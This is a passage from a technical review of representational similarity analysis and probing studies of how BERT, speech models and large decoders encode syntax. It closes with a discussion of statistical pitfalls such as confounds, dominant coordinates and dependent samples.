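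As a stricter control than random weights, the Dutch study used a model of the same design trained on non-speech sounds. Most linguistic scores exceeded this control's after about 10,000 training steps, but the score for dependency structure took about 50,000. It was also the only one to keep improving consistently when training continued from 100,000 to 200,000 steps. Syntactic information peaked in the seventh of twelve layers in two of the three types of model. In the third, a version of HuBERT trained to predict labels derived from an earlier HuBERT, it also fell in the final layers, while information about sounds and word forms stayed high.

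De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that a speech model may need to tell words apart before it can learn how they combine, though they note that only an intervention during training could test this. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes a sequence of learning stages in speech and text models.

### Separating syntax from vocabulary

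*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, addresses the overlap between syntax and vocabulary that limited *Wave to Syntax*. It reversed the usual direction of probing by fitting a regression that predicts the activations from known features of each word. The researchers then removed one group of features at a time and measured how much more of the variance went unexplained. If syntax only appeared to be present because it could be inferred from the words, removing the syntactic features while keeping the word features would make no difference.

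The word features were fastText vectors, which don't change with the sentence. The syntactic features included the part of speech, the grammatical relation, the depth of the word in the tree and the depth of the whole tree. Removing the syntactic features left more variance unexplained in BERT and in two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, so they explained some variance that the word features did not. Removing the word features left even more unexplained in all three models.

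The syntactic group also contained the word's position and the number of words in the utterance, so some of what the regression attributes to syntax could come from these two features instead. The larger effect of the word features is also hard to interpret, because a feature group's measured contribution depends on its size and richness, as the paper acknowledges. The result still makes a purely lexical explanation less likely, at least for these older models.

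### Large decoder models

Most current language models are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. No published study appears to use a tree kernel to compare a large decoder's sentence vectors with a treebank in any language, although a longer paper on another topic could easily include such an analysis. Tree kernels are still used for other kinds of tree. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) uses one to compare multilingual models' groupings of languages with the family tree of those languages. The closest studies of sentence structure use either a treebank or similarity analysis, but not both.

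*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applied structural probes to several models on the Penn Treebank. The smaller original BERT reconstructed the trees best, beating GPT-J, a far larger decoder, by 3 percentage points. One possible reason is that BERT's vector for a word can draw on the words after it, which a decoder's vector can't. In every model, the probe did worse on grammatical relations whose words typically stand further apart, so its success depends partly on how close words are in the sentence. GPT-J dates from 2021, so the result may not hold for current decoders.

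Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a much larger and newer model with 671 billion parameters. They had other language models generate about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *A clever fox hid behind a bush*. Their measure is close to RSA but considers only nearest neighbours. For example, they find the sentence nearest to the traveller sentence and check whether that sentence's partner is also near the fox sentence. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the arrangement of the sentences is unrelated to that of their partners.

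The score was above 0.7 in every layer when the vectors of the last six tokens were placed end to end. Averaging the vectors instead lowered the score, but it stayed above 0.4. Randomly paired sentences scored 0. Two smaller decoders, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, showed the same general pattern. Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech and removed the direction of that average from each sentence's vector. This reduced a linear classifier's best accuracy at identifying the sequence from 85% to 10%. Removing the direction for a different, randomly chosen sequence reduced it only to 81%.

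DeepSeek-V3 therefore encodes these part-of-speech sequences strongly, but sentences with the same sequence can have different trees. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of *I ate the mango with a spoon* and *I liked the twist in the plot*, which differ in structure because *with a spoon* attaches to *ate* and *in the plot* attaches to *the twist*. When they checked examples from their own data by hand, each sequence tended to have one structure. The sequence is thus a reasonable stand-in for the structure, but the data can't show which of the two the model encodes. The high scores in the earliest layers, where the model has done little to combine the words, suggest that much of the similarity comes from the words themselves. Sentences with the same sequence also have the same number of words, and no sentence has more than ten.

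Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, covered far more models, 43 in all, with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters. They used the last token's vector for each of about 7,700 generated sentences containing relative clauses. Their method resembles RSA with a hypothesis matrix, except that it learns how much each linguistic feature should count. If **d**_ij lists how sentences *i* and *j* differ on each feature (0 for the same tense and 1 for different tenses, for example), the predicted distance between their activation vectors is

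√(**d**_ijᵀ **W d**_ij),

where the method chooses the weights **W** to maximise the Spearman correlation with the actual distances.

On held-out sentences, the correlation was about 0.2 in the early and late layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle ones. In many of the models, the type and position of the relative clause also mattered most in the middle layers. Chrupała and Alishahi found a broadly similar profile in BERT, but with a later peak. The two sets of correlations are not comparable, because Jalouzot and colleagues fitted weights and included word frequency among their twelve features. Their generated sentences also lack most of the variety that makes a treebank difficult.

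The recent paper *Language Models That Accurately Represent Syntactic Structure Exhibit Higher Representational Similarity* used RSA to compare five models with fMRI recordings of people reading Dutch sentences. It measured how well the models represented syntax separately, with a structural probe, and found that models with more accurate syntax tended to match the brain recordings more closely.

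In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) fed six models, including Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, a stream of Chinese or English sentences, each with four units grouped into two phrases. They looked for artificial neurons whose activity repeated with every phrase or every sentence, then used RSA to compare the models' responses to Chinese with recordings from electrodes in the brains of 26 Chinese speakers. Gemma 2 matched the brain recordings better than its predecessor did, while Llama 3.1 matched them worse than Llama 2 did.

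## Constructed sentences that set rival hypotheses against each other

Chrupała and Alishahi compared several networks with one set of trees. An analyst can instead keep the network fixed and ask which of several hypothesis matrices fits it best. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, used this design to test whether BERT's vectors reflect particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. They generated their sentences from a small grammar they wrote, which let them control what varied between sentences. Their results describe an early BERT model and are now dated, but the design works for any network.

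### Verbs and their subjects

In *The doctors by the cars are ugly*, the subject of *are* is *doctors*, although *cars* is closer to the verb. BERT's vector for *are* would reflect *cars* more than *doctors* if BERT combined words mainly by distance, and the reverse if it followed the grammar. Lepori and McCoy tested this on 1,863 sentences of this form and on 1,869 with a relative clause between subject and verb, such as *The doctor that helps the lawyer is tall*. Any noun could appear in either position, as in *The cars by the doctors are ugly*. The two nouns in a sentence were always both singular or both plural, so the choice between *is* and *are* did not reveal which one was the subject.

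They took the vector for *is* or *are* from the last layer of the smaller BERT, because an earlier study had found that BERT's vectors are most specific to their context in the higher layers. (Abnar and colleagues had found BERT's first layer more sensitive to added context than its last, so the choice was debatable.)

Lepori and McCoy also assigned every sentence a vector under each hypothesis. They built these vectors from GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors that gives a word the same 300 numbers in every sentence and places words with similar meanings close together.

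- The subject hypothesis joins the verb's GloVe vector to the subject's, which gives 600 numbers.
- The other-noun hypothesis joins the verb's vector to that of the noun that isn't its subject.
- The null hypothesis joins the verb's vector to that of a random noun that doesn't occur in the sentence.

Consider these three sentences.

1. *The doctors by the cars are ugly.*
2. *The lawyers by the trees are ugly.*
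3. *The trees by the trucks are ugly.*

Sentence 1 is closer to sentence 2 under the subject hypothesis, because *doctors* and *lawyers* have similar meanings. It is closer to sentence 3 under the other-noun hypothesis, because *cars* and *trucks* have similar meanings. RSA tests which of these two patterns better matches the distances between BERT's vectors for *are*.

Lepori and McCoy drew 200 sentences at random and calculated the dissimilarity of every pair as 1 minus Spearman's ρ between the two sentences' vectors. They did this for BERT and for each hypothesis, then used Spearman's ρ again to correlate BERT's dissimilarity matrix with that of each hypothesis. They repeated the procedure for 100 samples.

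| Sentences | Subject | Other noun | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| With a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |

The subject fits best in both corpora, so closeness to the verb alone doesn't explain BERT's results. The other noun also fits better than a random one, which suggests that the verb's vector reflects both nouns to some degree.

### Why a random noun fits so well

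The null hypothesis scores 0.440 and 0.600, although its noun is unrelated to the sentence, because every hypothesis also includes the verb's GloVe vector. Two sentences with the same verb thus have 300 of their 600 numbers in common. BERT's vectors for *is* very likely differ from its vectors for *are* too. All the matrices therefore separate pairs with the same verb from pairs with different verbs, which is enough to produce a substantial correlation.

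A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each dissimilarity is the sum of a part that depends on whether the verbs match and a part that depends on everything else, and that "everything else" in BERT is unrelated to the random nouns. If the verb accounts for a share *a* of the variance in BERT's matrix and a share *b* in the null matrix, the correlation between the matrices is

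r = √(a × b).

For instance, if *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.65, then r = √0.195 = 0.44. These two shares are invented, but they show that the verb alone could produce a score like the one in the table.

Lepori and McCoy included the verb to control for its effect. They didn't expect any hypothesis to fit well in absolute terms, because a BERT vector is unlikely to be half verb and half noun. All three hypotheses share this exaggeration, so Lepori and McCoy interpreted only the differences between the scores.

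Those differences are small. In the sentences with prepositional phrases, the subject scores 0.084 above the null and the other noun 0.038, a difference of 0.046. In those with relative clauses, the subject scores 0.067 above the null and the other noun 0.051, a difference of 0.016. So with relative clauses, the other noun has nearly as much influence on the verb's vector as the subject does.

Both nouns in the sentence may score above the null partly because they agree with the verb in number. The random noun may not agree, since the only stated requirement was that it didn't occur in the sentence. Agreement would raise the scores of both real nouns, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

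### Swapping the positions of the nouns

The subject was always the first noun in the sentence, so a network that gave extra weight to the first noun, whatever its grammatical role, would have produced the same result. The second experiment deals with this problem by using pronouns, in sentences built like these.

- *The lawyer thinks the painter admires himself.*
- *The lawyer thinks the painter admires him.*

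*Himself* has to refer to the painter, and *him* can't. Lepori and McCoy treated *him* as referring to the first noun, here *the lawyer*, though it could also refer to someone the sentence doesn't mention. They generated 1,828 sentences of the first kind and 1,826 of the second, and built the hypotheses as before, with the pronoun in place of the verb.

For *himself* and similar pronouns, the antecedent scored 0.717, the other noun 0.696 and the null 0.663. For *him* and similar pronouns, the scores were 0.726, 0.715 and 0.691.

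The antecedent is the second noun in one corpus and the first in the other. If BERT always favoured the first noun or the nearest one, the antecedent hypothesis would have fit better in only one corpus. It fit better in both, so position alone can't explain the result. Lepori and McCoy don't report an untrained control, but this design partly makes up for that. A network with random weights might well favour one position, but nothing would systematically make it favour different positions after *him* and *himself*.

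The antecedent's leads over the other noun are only 0.021 and 0.011. If preferences for the antecedent and for the nearer noun simply added up, they would be 0.016 and 0.005 respectively. These estimates are rough at best, because differences in sentence structure make scores hard to compare across corpora, as Lepori and McCoy warn.

Swapping the nouns doesn't rule out an effect of agreement. The high null scores suggest that each corpus contained several different pronouns, since a pronoun that never changed would contribute nothing to the distances. If *himself* appeared alongside *herself* or *themselves*, the pronoun would always agree with its antecedent but not always with the other noun. The antecedent's GloVe vector would share some information with the pronoun, which could improve its fit even if BERT's vector contained nothing about the antecedent. Lepori and McCoy prevented this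 for the verbs by matching the nouns in number, but they don't mention doing so for the pronouns.

### The main verb in a sentence vector

In their third experiment, on whole sentences, Lepori and McCoy tested whether the main verb, which is the root of a dependency tree, also has the most influence on BERT's CLS vector. They used four types of sentence, from *The painter swims* to *A scary lawyer likes the red chair*, with ten possible words for each noun, verb or adjective. Each hypothesis was the GloVe vector for just one of these words. The null hypothesis used a verb that didn't occur in the sentence.

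| Sentences | Verb | Subject | Subject's adjective | Object | Object's adjective | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | 0.221 | 0.104 | – | – | – | −0.034 |
| Intransitive with adjective | 0.218 | 0.113 | 0.148 | – | – | 0.010 |
| Transitive | 0.301 | 0.113 | – | 0.185 | – | 0.017 |
| Transitive with adjectives | 0.313 | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.055 | 0.014 |

The null's score is close to zero here because it shares no words with the sentence. This fits the explanation for its high scores in the other two experiments.

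The verb has a clear lead in every row, but its place in the tree may not be the reason. Each sentence contains only one verb, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being the main verb from the effect of being a verb. A sentence such as *The guest who ordered a meal left* could, because *ordered* is a verb but not the root. Lepori and McCoy gave every position the same number of possible words but don't report controlling for how much those words differed in meaning. If the ten verbs varied more in meaning than the ten nouns, that could also make the sentence vectors depend more on the verb, regardless of grammar.

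The object also fits better than the subject in both transitive corpora. Dependency trees don't predict this difference, since both nouns attach directly to the verb. Lepori and McCoy had no explanation for it.

### What the p-values mean

Lepori and McCoy report p < 0.001 for all the differences between hypotheses in the verb and pronoun experiments, and for the main verb's lead over every other hypothesis. They used a sign test, which counts the samples, out of 100, in which one hypothesis does better than another. If neither hypothesis were better, each sample would be like a coin toss, so a count of 67 or more for either hypothesis gives a p-value below 0.001.

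The test assumes that the samples are independent, but they all come from the same corpus. When each sample contains 200 of 1,863 sentences, two samples share about 21 sentences on average, and each sentence appears in about 11 of the 100 samples. The overlap is larger for the intransitive corpus, where Lepori and McCoy drew 50 sentences at a time from only 200, so two samples share a quarter of their sentences on average.

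Because of this, a researcher can lower the p-value by drawing more samples. If 68% of samples favour the subject, p is 0.11 with 25 samples (17 of 25) and 0.0004 with 100 (68 of 100), although the corpus is the same. The p-values therefore show that the differences are consistent within each corpus, but they are little evidence of whether the same differences would appear with other words. The main-verb result for each corpus depends on only ten verbs, which have 45 distances between them, and resampling cannot add more.

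A better test would generate new corpora with different vocabulary and count each corpus once. If ten such corpora all favoured the subject, the p-value would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, and would support a conclusion about new words. Counted this way, the four corpora in the verb and pronoun experiments give only p = 0.125, even though all four results are in the same direction.

Shuffling labels also avoids the problem, even if the null fits well. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) obtained vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, for phrases such as *icy water* and *boiling water* and for temperatures in degrees Celsius. They calculated the differences between pairs of vectors in each set, for instance from icy to boiling water and from 1 to 100 °C, and used RSA to compare the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.62. When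 they shuffled the labels so that phrases no longer corresponded to the right temperatures, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two differences that share an endpoint are similar whatever the labels. The real correlation was far above the shuffled ones (p ≤ 0.0002). More shuffles would make this p-value more precise but wouldn't push it steadily towards zero the way extra samples do in the sign test.

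### When word vectors acquire linguistic structure

Hypothesis matrices can also show when a network learns something. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) studied two open language models much larger than BERT, Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. It analysed checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, using 153 from Pythia and 186 from OLMo. Its main results concern the vocabulary embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before any layer processes them. The items are therefore single words, and the results can't show how a model represents sentences.

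For meaning, they used human similarity ratings from two collections of word pairs, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, along with distances between GloVe vectors. For grammar, they built several matrices that give two words a distance of 0 if they belong to the same class and a larger distance if they don't. The classes were:

- parts of speech, taken from the English Web Treebank;
- Wiktionary tags, such as *transitive* or *informal*;
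- VerbNet classes, which group verbs that take the same kinds of arguments;
- a combination of part of speech and Wiktionary tags, with intermediate distances for words that match on only one;
- random groups of the same number and size as the VerbNet classes, as a control.

Both kinds of structure appeared early. In Pythia, the correlation with SimLex ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of roughly 142,000 training steps. The correlations with parts of speech, Wiktionary tags and VerbNet classes peaked after about 15% of training, then settled at a lower level. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar but sharper rise and fall in their artificial languages, where much of the early structure faded. OLMo gave similar results to Pythia, except that its match with parts of speech kept rising after the early jump. In Pythia, the combined matrix fitted best of the grammatical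 hypotheses, and its fit improved more steadily.

The embeddings kept changing after these correlations levelled off. A matrix of differences in frequency rank fitted Pythia's embeddings increasingly well throughout training, as words of similar frequency moved closer together. The pairs that moved closest after step 20,000 were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as *galaxy* and *galaxies*.

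Papadimitriou and Prince also compared two kinds of semantic closeness, similarity (*car* and *truck*) and mere relatedness (*car* and *road*). The final Pythia embeddings correlated at 0.56 with human ratings for similar pairs but at only 0.21 for related pairs. The gap was much smaller for the GloVe vectors, which correlated at 0.59 and 0.50.

The semantic matrices had higher correlations than the grammatical ones, but this doesn't mean the embeddings encode more meaning than grammar. Papadimitriou and Prince used Kendall's τ, which can't reach 1 when one matrix contains many ties and the other has none. If 2% of verb pairs share a class, for example, even a perfect match with a matrix of zeros and ones can score no higher than 0.04 or 0.20, depending on the version of τ. The combined matrix has more distinct values, so it can reach a higher score. Comparisons across training are safer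 because the hypothesis matrix stays the same.

Word frequency is a harder problem. The most frequent words are largely function words such as *the* and *of*, and Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of frequency from those of some other factors. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) correlates the larger BERT's word representations with several matrices and reports 0.22 for people's ratings of the words' concreteness and 0.19 for word frequency. An analyst who tested only concreteness could easily overlook the effect of frequency.

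### Rival hypotheses in newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Lepori and McCoy's tests of subjects and antecedents on a current language model. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) comes close in its materials, which include pairs of sentences with the same or reversed roles, but it searched for those roles with a trained classifier in the experiment that covered individual units and attention heads. (An attention head is a component of a layer that passes information between tokens.)

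The nearest equivalent concerns abstract patterns. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary words that followed either an ABA rule (*dog tree dog*) or an ABB rule (*tree dog dog*). Both examples end in *dog*, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. An attention head's output for the final *dog* should therefore look different in the two sequences if it represents roles, and the same if it represents words.

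Yang and colleagues built a similarity matrix for each hypothesis and compared both with the outputs of several groups of heads. A group in the early layers mostly matched the role matrix but retained some information about the words. A group in later layers, which retrieves the word to be produced, matched the word matrix. They judged these matches by eye and reported no correlations, so it is hard to say how much better one hypothesis fitted than the other. Their evidence that the heads matter for the task is stronger, because disabling any of the groups reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero.

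Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small Transformers on a similar task. RSA again showed that certain heads gave similar outputs for sequences with the same rule, whatever the words. Li and Webb then swapped the average activations for roles A and B to see whether the network's answer changed to fit the other rule. It almost never did in networks trained on 200 examples, and always did in those trained on 100,000 or more. RSA alone can't show that a network uses a representation in this way.

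Cowley and colleagues used more recent models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B, as well as Gemma. They tested whether words for arguments have the same arrangement as words for war, with *attack* corresponding to *criticise* and *surrender* to *concede*. The arrangements matched better than shuffled pairings did in all three models. This hypothesis is about meaning, and hypotheses about grammar remain largely untested with this design on current models.

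### Compared with a treebank correlation

The two designs measure almost entirely different things. Chrupała and Alishahi varied sentence structure and ignored the words, whereas Lepori and McCoy varied the words within a fixed structure. If the words were removed, the trees within each of Lepori and McCoy's verb corpora would be identical apart from labels for singular and plural, so a tree kernel would have almost no variation to correlate with. Lepori and McCoy's results suggest that a word's grammatical role affects how strongly it influences another word's vector, but they don't show that BERT gives sentences with different structures different vectors.

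A constant structure removes several of the confounds in the treebank experiment. BERT's best treebank correlation of 0.32 might partly reflect sentence length, parts of speech or genre. None of these can explain why the subject fits better than the other noun, because they hardly vary within a corpus. The comparison is also easier to interpret, since both hypotheses have the same form and include the same verb. (When Lepori and McCoy tried to answer the same question with probes, they had little success.)

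A treebank, on the other hand, contains the range of structures that people write, including ones that a researcher wouldn't think to test. Researchers can also use it to compare different networks on the same sentences, with untrained versions as a baseline. Comparing hypotheses only ranks the hypotheses tested, and the best of them may still describe the network poorly. It can't rank two hypotheses if the sentences give them the same matrix, as happened with "subject" and "first noun" in the verb experiment.

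## What a correlation between similarity matrices can miss or mistake

RSA can give a low score for a property that a network encodes perfectly, or a high score for two systems that work in completely different ways, because the score depends only on distances between items. Each distance combines all the ways the two items differ.

### Information that barely affects the distances

Suppose a network gives four sentences the activation vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The second coordinate is 1 for questions and 0 for statements, and the first encodes something else, such as the topic. A hypothesis matrix for questions has a dissimilarity of 0 between two questions or two statements, and 1 between a question and a statement. The table compares this matrix with the squared Euclidean distances between the activation vectors, before and after multiplying the first coordinate by ten.

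| Pair | Hypothesis | Original distance | First coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation with the hypothesis is r = 0.50 for the original distances and −0.49 for the stretched ones. Yet the second coordinate hasn't changed, and a linear probe that ignores the first coordinate identifies the questions perfectly in both cases.

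The correlation turns negative, rather than just falling to zero, because the set is so small. Two different items with the same first coordinate must differ on the second. In a large set with many sentences of each type this effect disappears, and the correlation is 0.71 before the stretching and 0.01 after it. More generally, suppose a network encodes several independent yes-or-no properties, each true of half the items. If v₁, v₂, … are the amounts of variance in the activations that the properties account for, the hypothesis matrix for property *k* correlates with the squared distances at

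r_k = v_k / √(v₁² + v₂² + …).

A property that accounts for a tenth as much variance as another gets about a tenth of the other's RSA score, however reliably the network encodes it.

RSA can also fail to detect missing information. If a second network has the stretched first coordinate but lacks the second coordinate, its distances are 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0. These correlate with the first network's distances at more than 0.9999, although a probe could do no better than chance at identifying which of the second network's sentences are questions.

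One remedy is to standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This restores the correlation of 0.50, but only because each property has its own coordinate. If the activations were rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates would mix the two properties and have the same spread, so standardising would not change the correlation. Whitening the activations, which gives every direction the same variance, would still work after the rotation, but it would give directions that contain only noise as much weight as the rest. And if a network has at least as many coordinates as there are items, whitening will generally put all the items at the same distance from each other, leaving no differences in similarity to compare.

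### Coordinates that dominate language models

Real language models can have even more lopsided activations than this example. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, four models from 2018 and 2019 whose activations have 768 coordinates. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

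Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution is easy to calculate. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two of XLNet's layers, a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of the average similarity.

A large value shared by every token would have little effect on RSA, because it would raise all the similarities together. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also tested whether the dominant coordinates determine which pairs are more similar than others. They removed these coordinates, recalculated the similarities and compared them with the original ones. With one coordinate removed from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. Euclidean distance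 led to similar conclusions.

These coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the distances. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. The difference between the two effects was smaller in BERT. The coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the input.

Chrupała and Alishahi used the CLS vector, which always occupies the first position, so position can't have caused differences between their sentence vectors. But other information could dominate CLS vectors, and results for random tokens can't show whether it does. Recalculating the treebank scores from standardised activations would be a simple way to check.

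Timkey and van Schijndel tested several remedies by comparing the models' word similarities with human ratings. Standardising was the most successful, and it improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary a great deal. Lepori and McCoy used Spearman's ρ between vectors, which replaces each vector's values with their ranks, so an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest of 768 ranks. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, using ranks improved the match in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did.

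After these corrections, the later layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Earlier researchers had interpreted poor matches in the last layers as a sign that those layers specialise in the training task. A few coordinates might also partly explain the decline that Chrupała and Alishahi found near the end of BERT, but results from word ratings can't establish whether this explanation holds for syntax.

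### Features that take up unequal amounts of variance

Training can give one property far more variance than another even if the network needs both equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report the value of one input (easy) and whether the sum of four others was odd (hard). It learned to do both perfectly on new lists.

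*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. By the formula above, a hypothesis matrix for the hard feature would have a correlation of at most 0.10 with the squared distances.

In one of these networks, the hard feature mattered despite its low variance. Shifting the activations along the direction for the hard feature reversed the network's answers about it without affecting the answers about the easy feature. Reversing the answers about the easy feature took a much larger shift along its own direction.

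Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two main causes. First, the networks learned the easy feature earlier, and training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Second, there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking for "X or Y, but not both" or for "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate steps take up variance that the final answer doesn't explain. When the researchers trained the networks on the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to all patterns of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

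The imbalance can make RSA rank networks in a misleading order. In *Representation biases*, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task weren't very similar even to each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

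The evidence is mixed on whether RSA underestimates syntax because syntax is complex. Lampinen and colleagues also trained Transformers to answer questions about strings of nested brackets, with an encoder that processed the input and a decoder that produced the answers. Nesting depth accounted for the most variance at the end of the encoder, but the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, accounted for the most just before the output. With English sentences generated from a grammar, sentence structure dominated the encoder and the identity of particular nouns dominated the layer before the output. RSA could therefore exaggerate syntax in one part of a network and understate it in another. However, these networks were explicitly trained to report structure, so the variance in a language model might be distributed differently.

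Predicting the activations from each feature, as Lampinen and colleagues did, at least reveals the imbalance, but it doesn't show how much the network relies on each feature. The regressions in *Beyond Decodability* have the same limitation.

### Matches that come from the choice of items

Two systems can also get a high RSA score by responding to different properties that happen to be correlated in the inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. In their simplest demonstration, one system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between inputs and another's on the angle between them. Their RSA score is high on a set of imaginary birds and bicycles, for which distance and angle are correlated, and low on a set of dogs and aeroplanes, for which they aren't.

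Their second simulation used networks that classify photographs into ten categories. They trained one network normally and others on photographs with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These other networks relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and performing near chance without it.

In one condition, Dujmović and colleagues chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them reflected the distances between categories in the normal network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. The score was much lower when the pixel distances were unrelated to the category distances, or when the relation was reversed. In another simulation, a network that relied only on a small patch added to each image matched recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex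 as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

These simulations show that a mimic effect is possible, but Dujmović and colleagues deliberately arranged the pixels and patches to produce it. They argue that ordinary categories could have a similar effect. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so the similarity matrix of a network that responds to shape could correlate with that of a network that responds to colour.

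This is at least as likely with sentences, since longer sentences tend to have both more commas and deeper trees. If a network encoded only the number of commas, its similarities between sentences would still somewhat resemble those based on their trees.

*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* concludes that researchers need to manipulate the images experimentally to remove such confounds. Lepori and McCoy similarly generated sentences that hardly varied in length or structure. An analyst using a treebank can't generate the sentences, so they have to select among the existing ones or correct for the confound statistically.

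### Entering the confound as a matrix

A control matrix contains the dissimilarities that a suspected confound would produce, for instance the differences in sentence length. With one control, the analyst can calculate a partial correlation, which removes whatever the control predicts from both of the other matrices before correlating them. If *N* is the neural matrix, *H* the hypothesis and *L* the control, the partial correlation is

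r_NH·L = (r_NH − r_NL r_HL) / √((1 − r_NL²)(1 − r_HL²)).

In the earlier four-sentence example, the made-up neural dissimilarities correlated at 0.89 with a relative-clause hypothesis and at 0.72 with length. The hypothesis and length correlate with each other at 0.93. Controlling for length reduces the correlation with relative clauses only slightly, to 0.85. Controlling for relative clauses instead turns the correlation with length negative, at −0.60. Relative clauses therefore explain these numbers better than length does, though four sentences would be far too few for a real conclusion.

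When there are several variables to control for, the analyst fits a regression like the one in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. Its 102 participants were learning an artificial language of 13 words. The regression had to control for stimulus length and block because each block contained only noun phrases, only short sentences or only longer ones. The recordings lasted 2.4, 6.3 or 7.6 seconds depending on the type, so a brain region that responded only to duration would have matched any model that distinguished phrases from sentences.

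But the same controls can also remove grammatical information. The length and block matrices together largely identify the type of construction, so after controlling for them, a model's score barely reflects whether it distinguishes a noun phrase from a sentence. Controlling for length in a treebank also removes some grammatical information, because an extra clause changes a sentence's structure and makes it longer. A partial score near zero could then mean either that the network encodes only length or that length and structure are too closely related to separate.

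A control matrix also assumes a particular form for the confound. If a network strongly distinguishes three-word sentences from six-word ones but hardly distinguishes thirty-word sentences from thirty-three-word ones, a matrix of plain length differences will remove only part of the effect of length. Regression also can't correct for a confound that nobody has thought of, which is why Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this kind of correction is enough.

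### How many observations a matrix contains

The 2,002 sentences in Chrupała and Alishahi's treebank experiment make about two million pairs, but each sentence appears in 2,001 of them, so the pairs are not independent. If they were, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.0007, and even the difference between InferSent's best score of 0.30 and BERT's 0.32 would look decisive. The true uncertainty depends on the number of sentences and is normally much larger.

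A permutation test handles the overlap correctly, but the analyst needs to bootstrap over items to estimate how much a score would change with other sentences.

1. Draw 2,002 sentences at random from the original 2,002, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Look up the neural and tree dissimilarities for every pair in the new sample, leaving out pairs that consist of a sentence and its own copy.
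3. Calculate the RSA score.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is an approximate confidence interval.

Pairs of identical items would artificially raise the correlation, as would the zeros on the diagonal of an ordinary matrix. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) notes that the diagonal should reflect how reliably a brain responds to a repeated item, which researchers typically don't estimate. A language model with its random components switched off gives the same vector each time it processes the same item, so its diagonal zeros are correct but uninformative.

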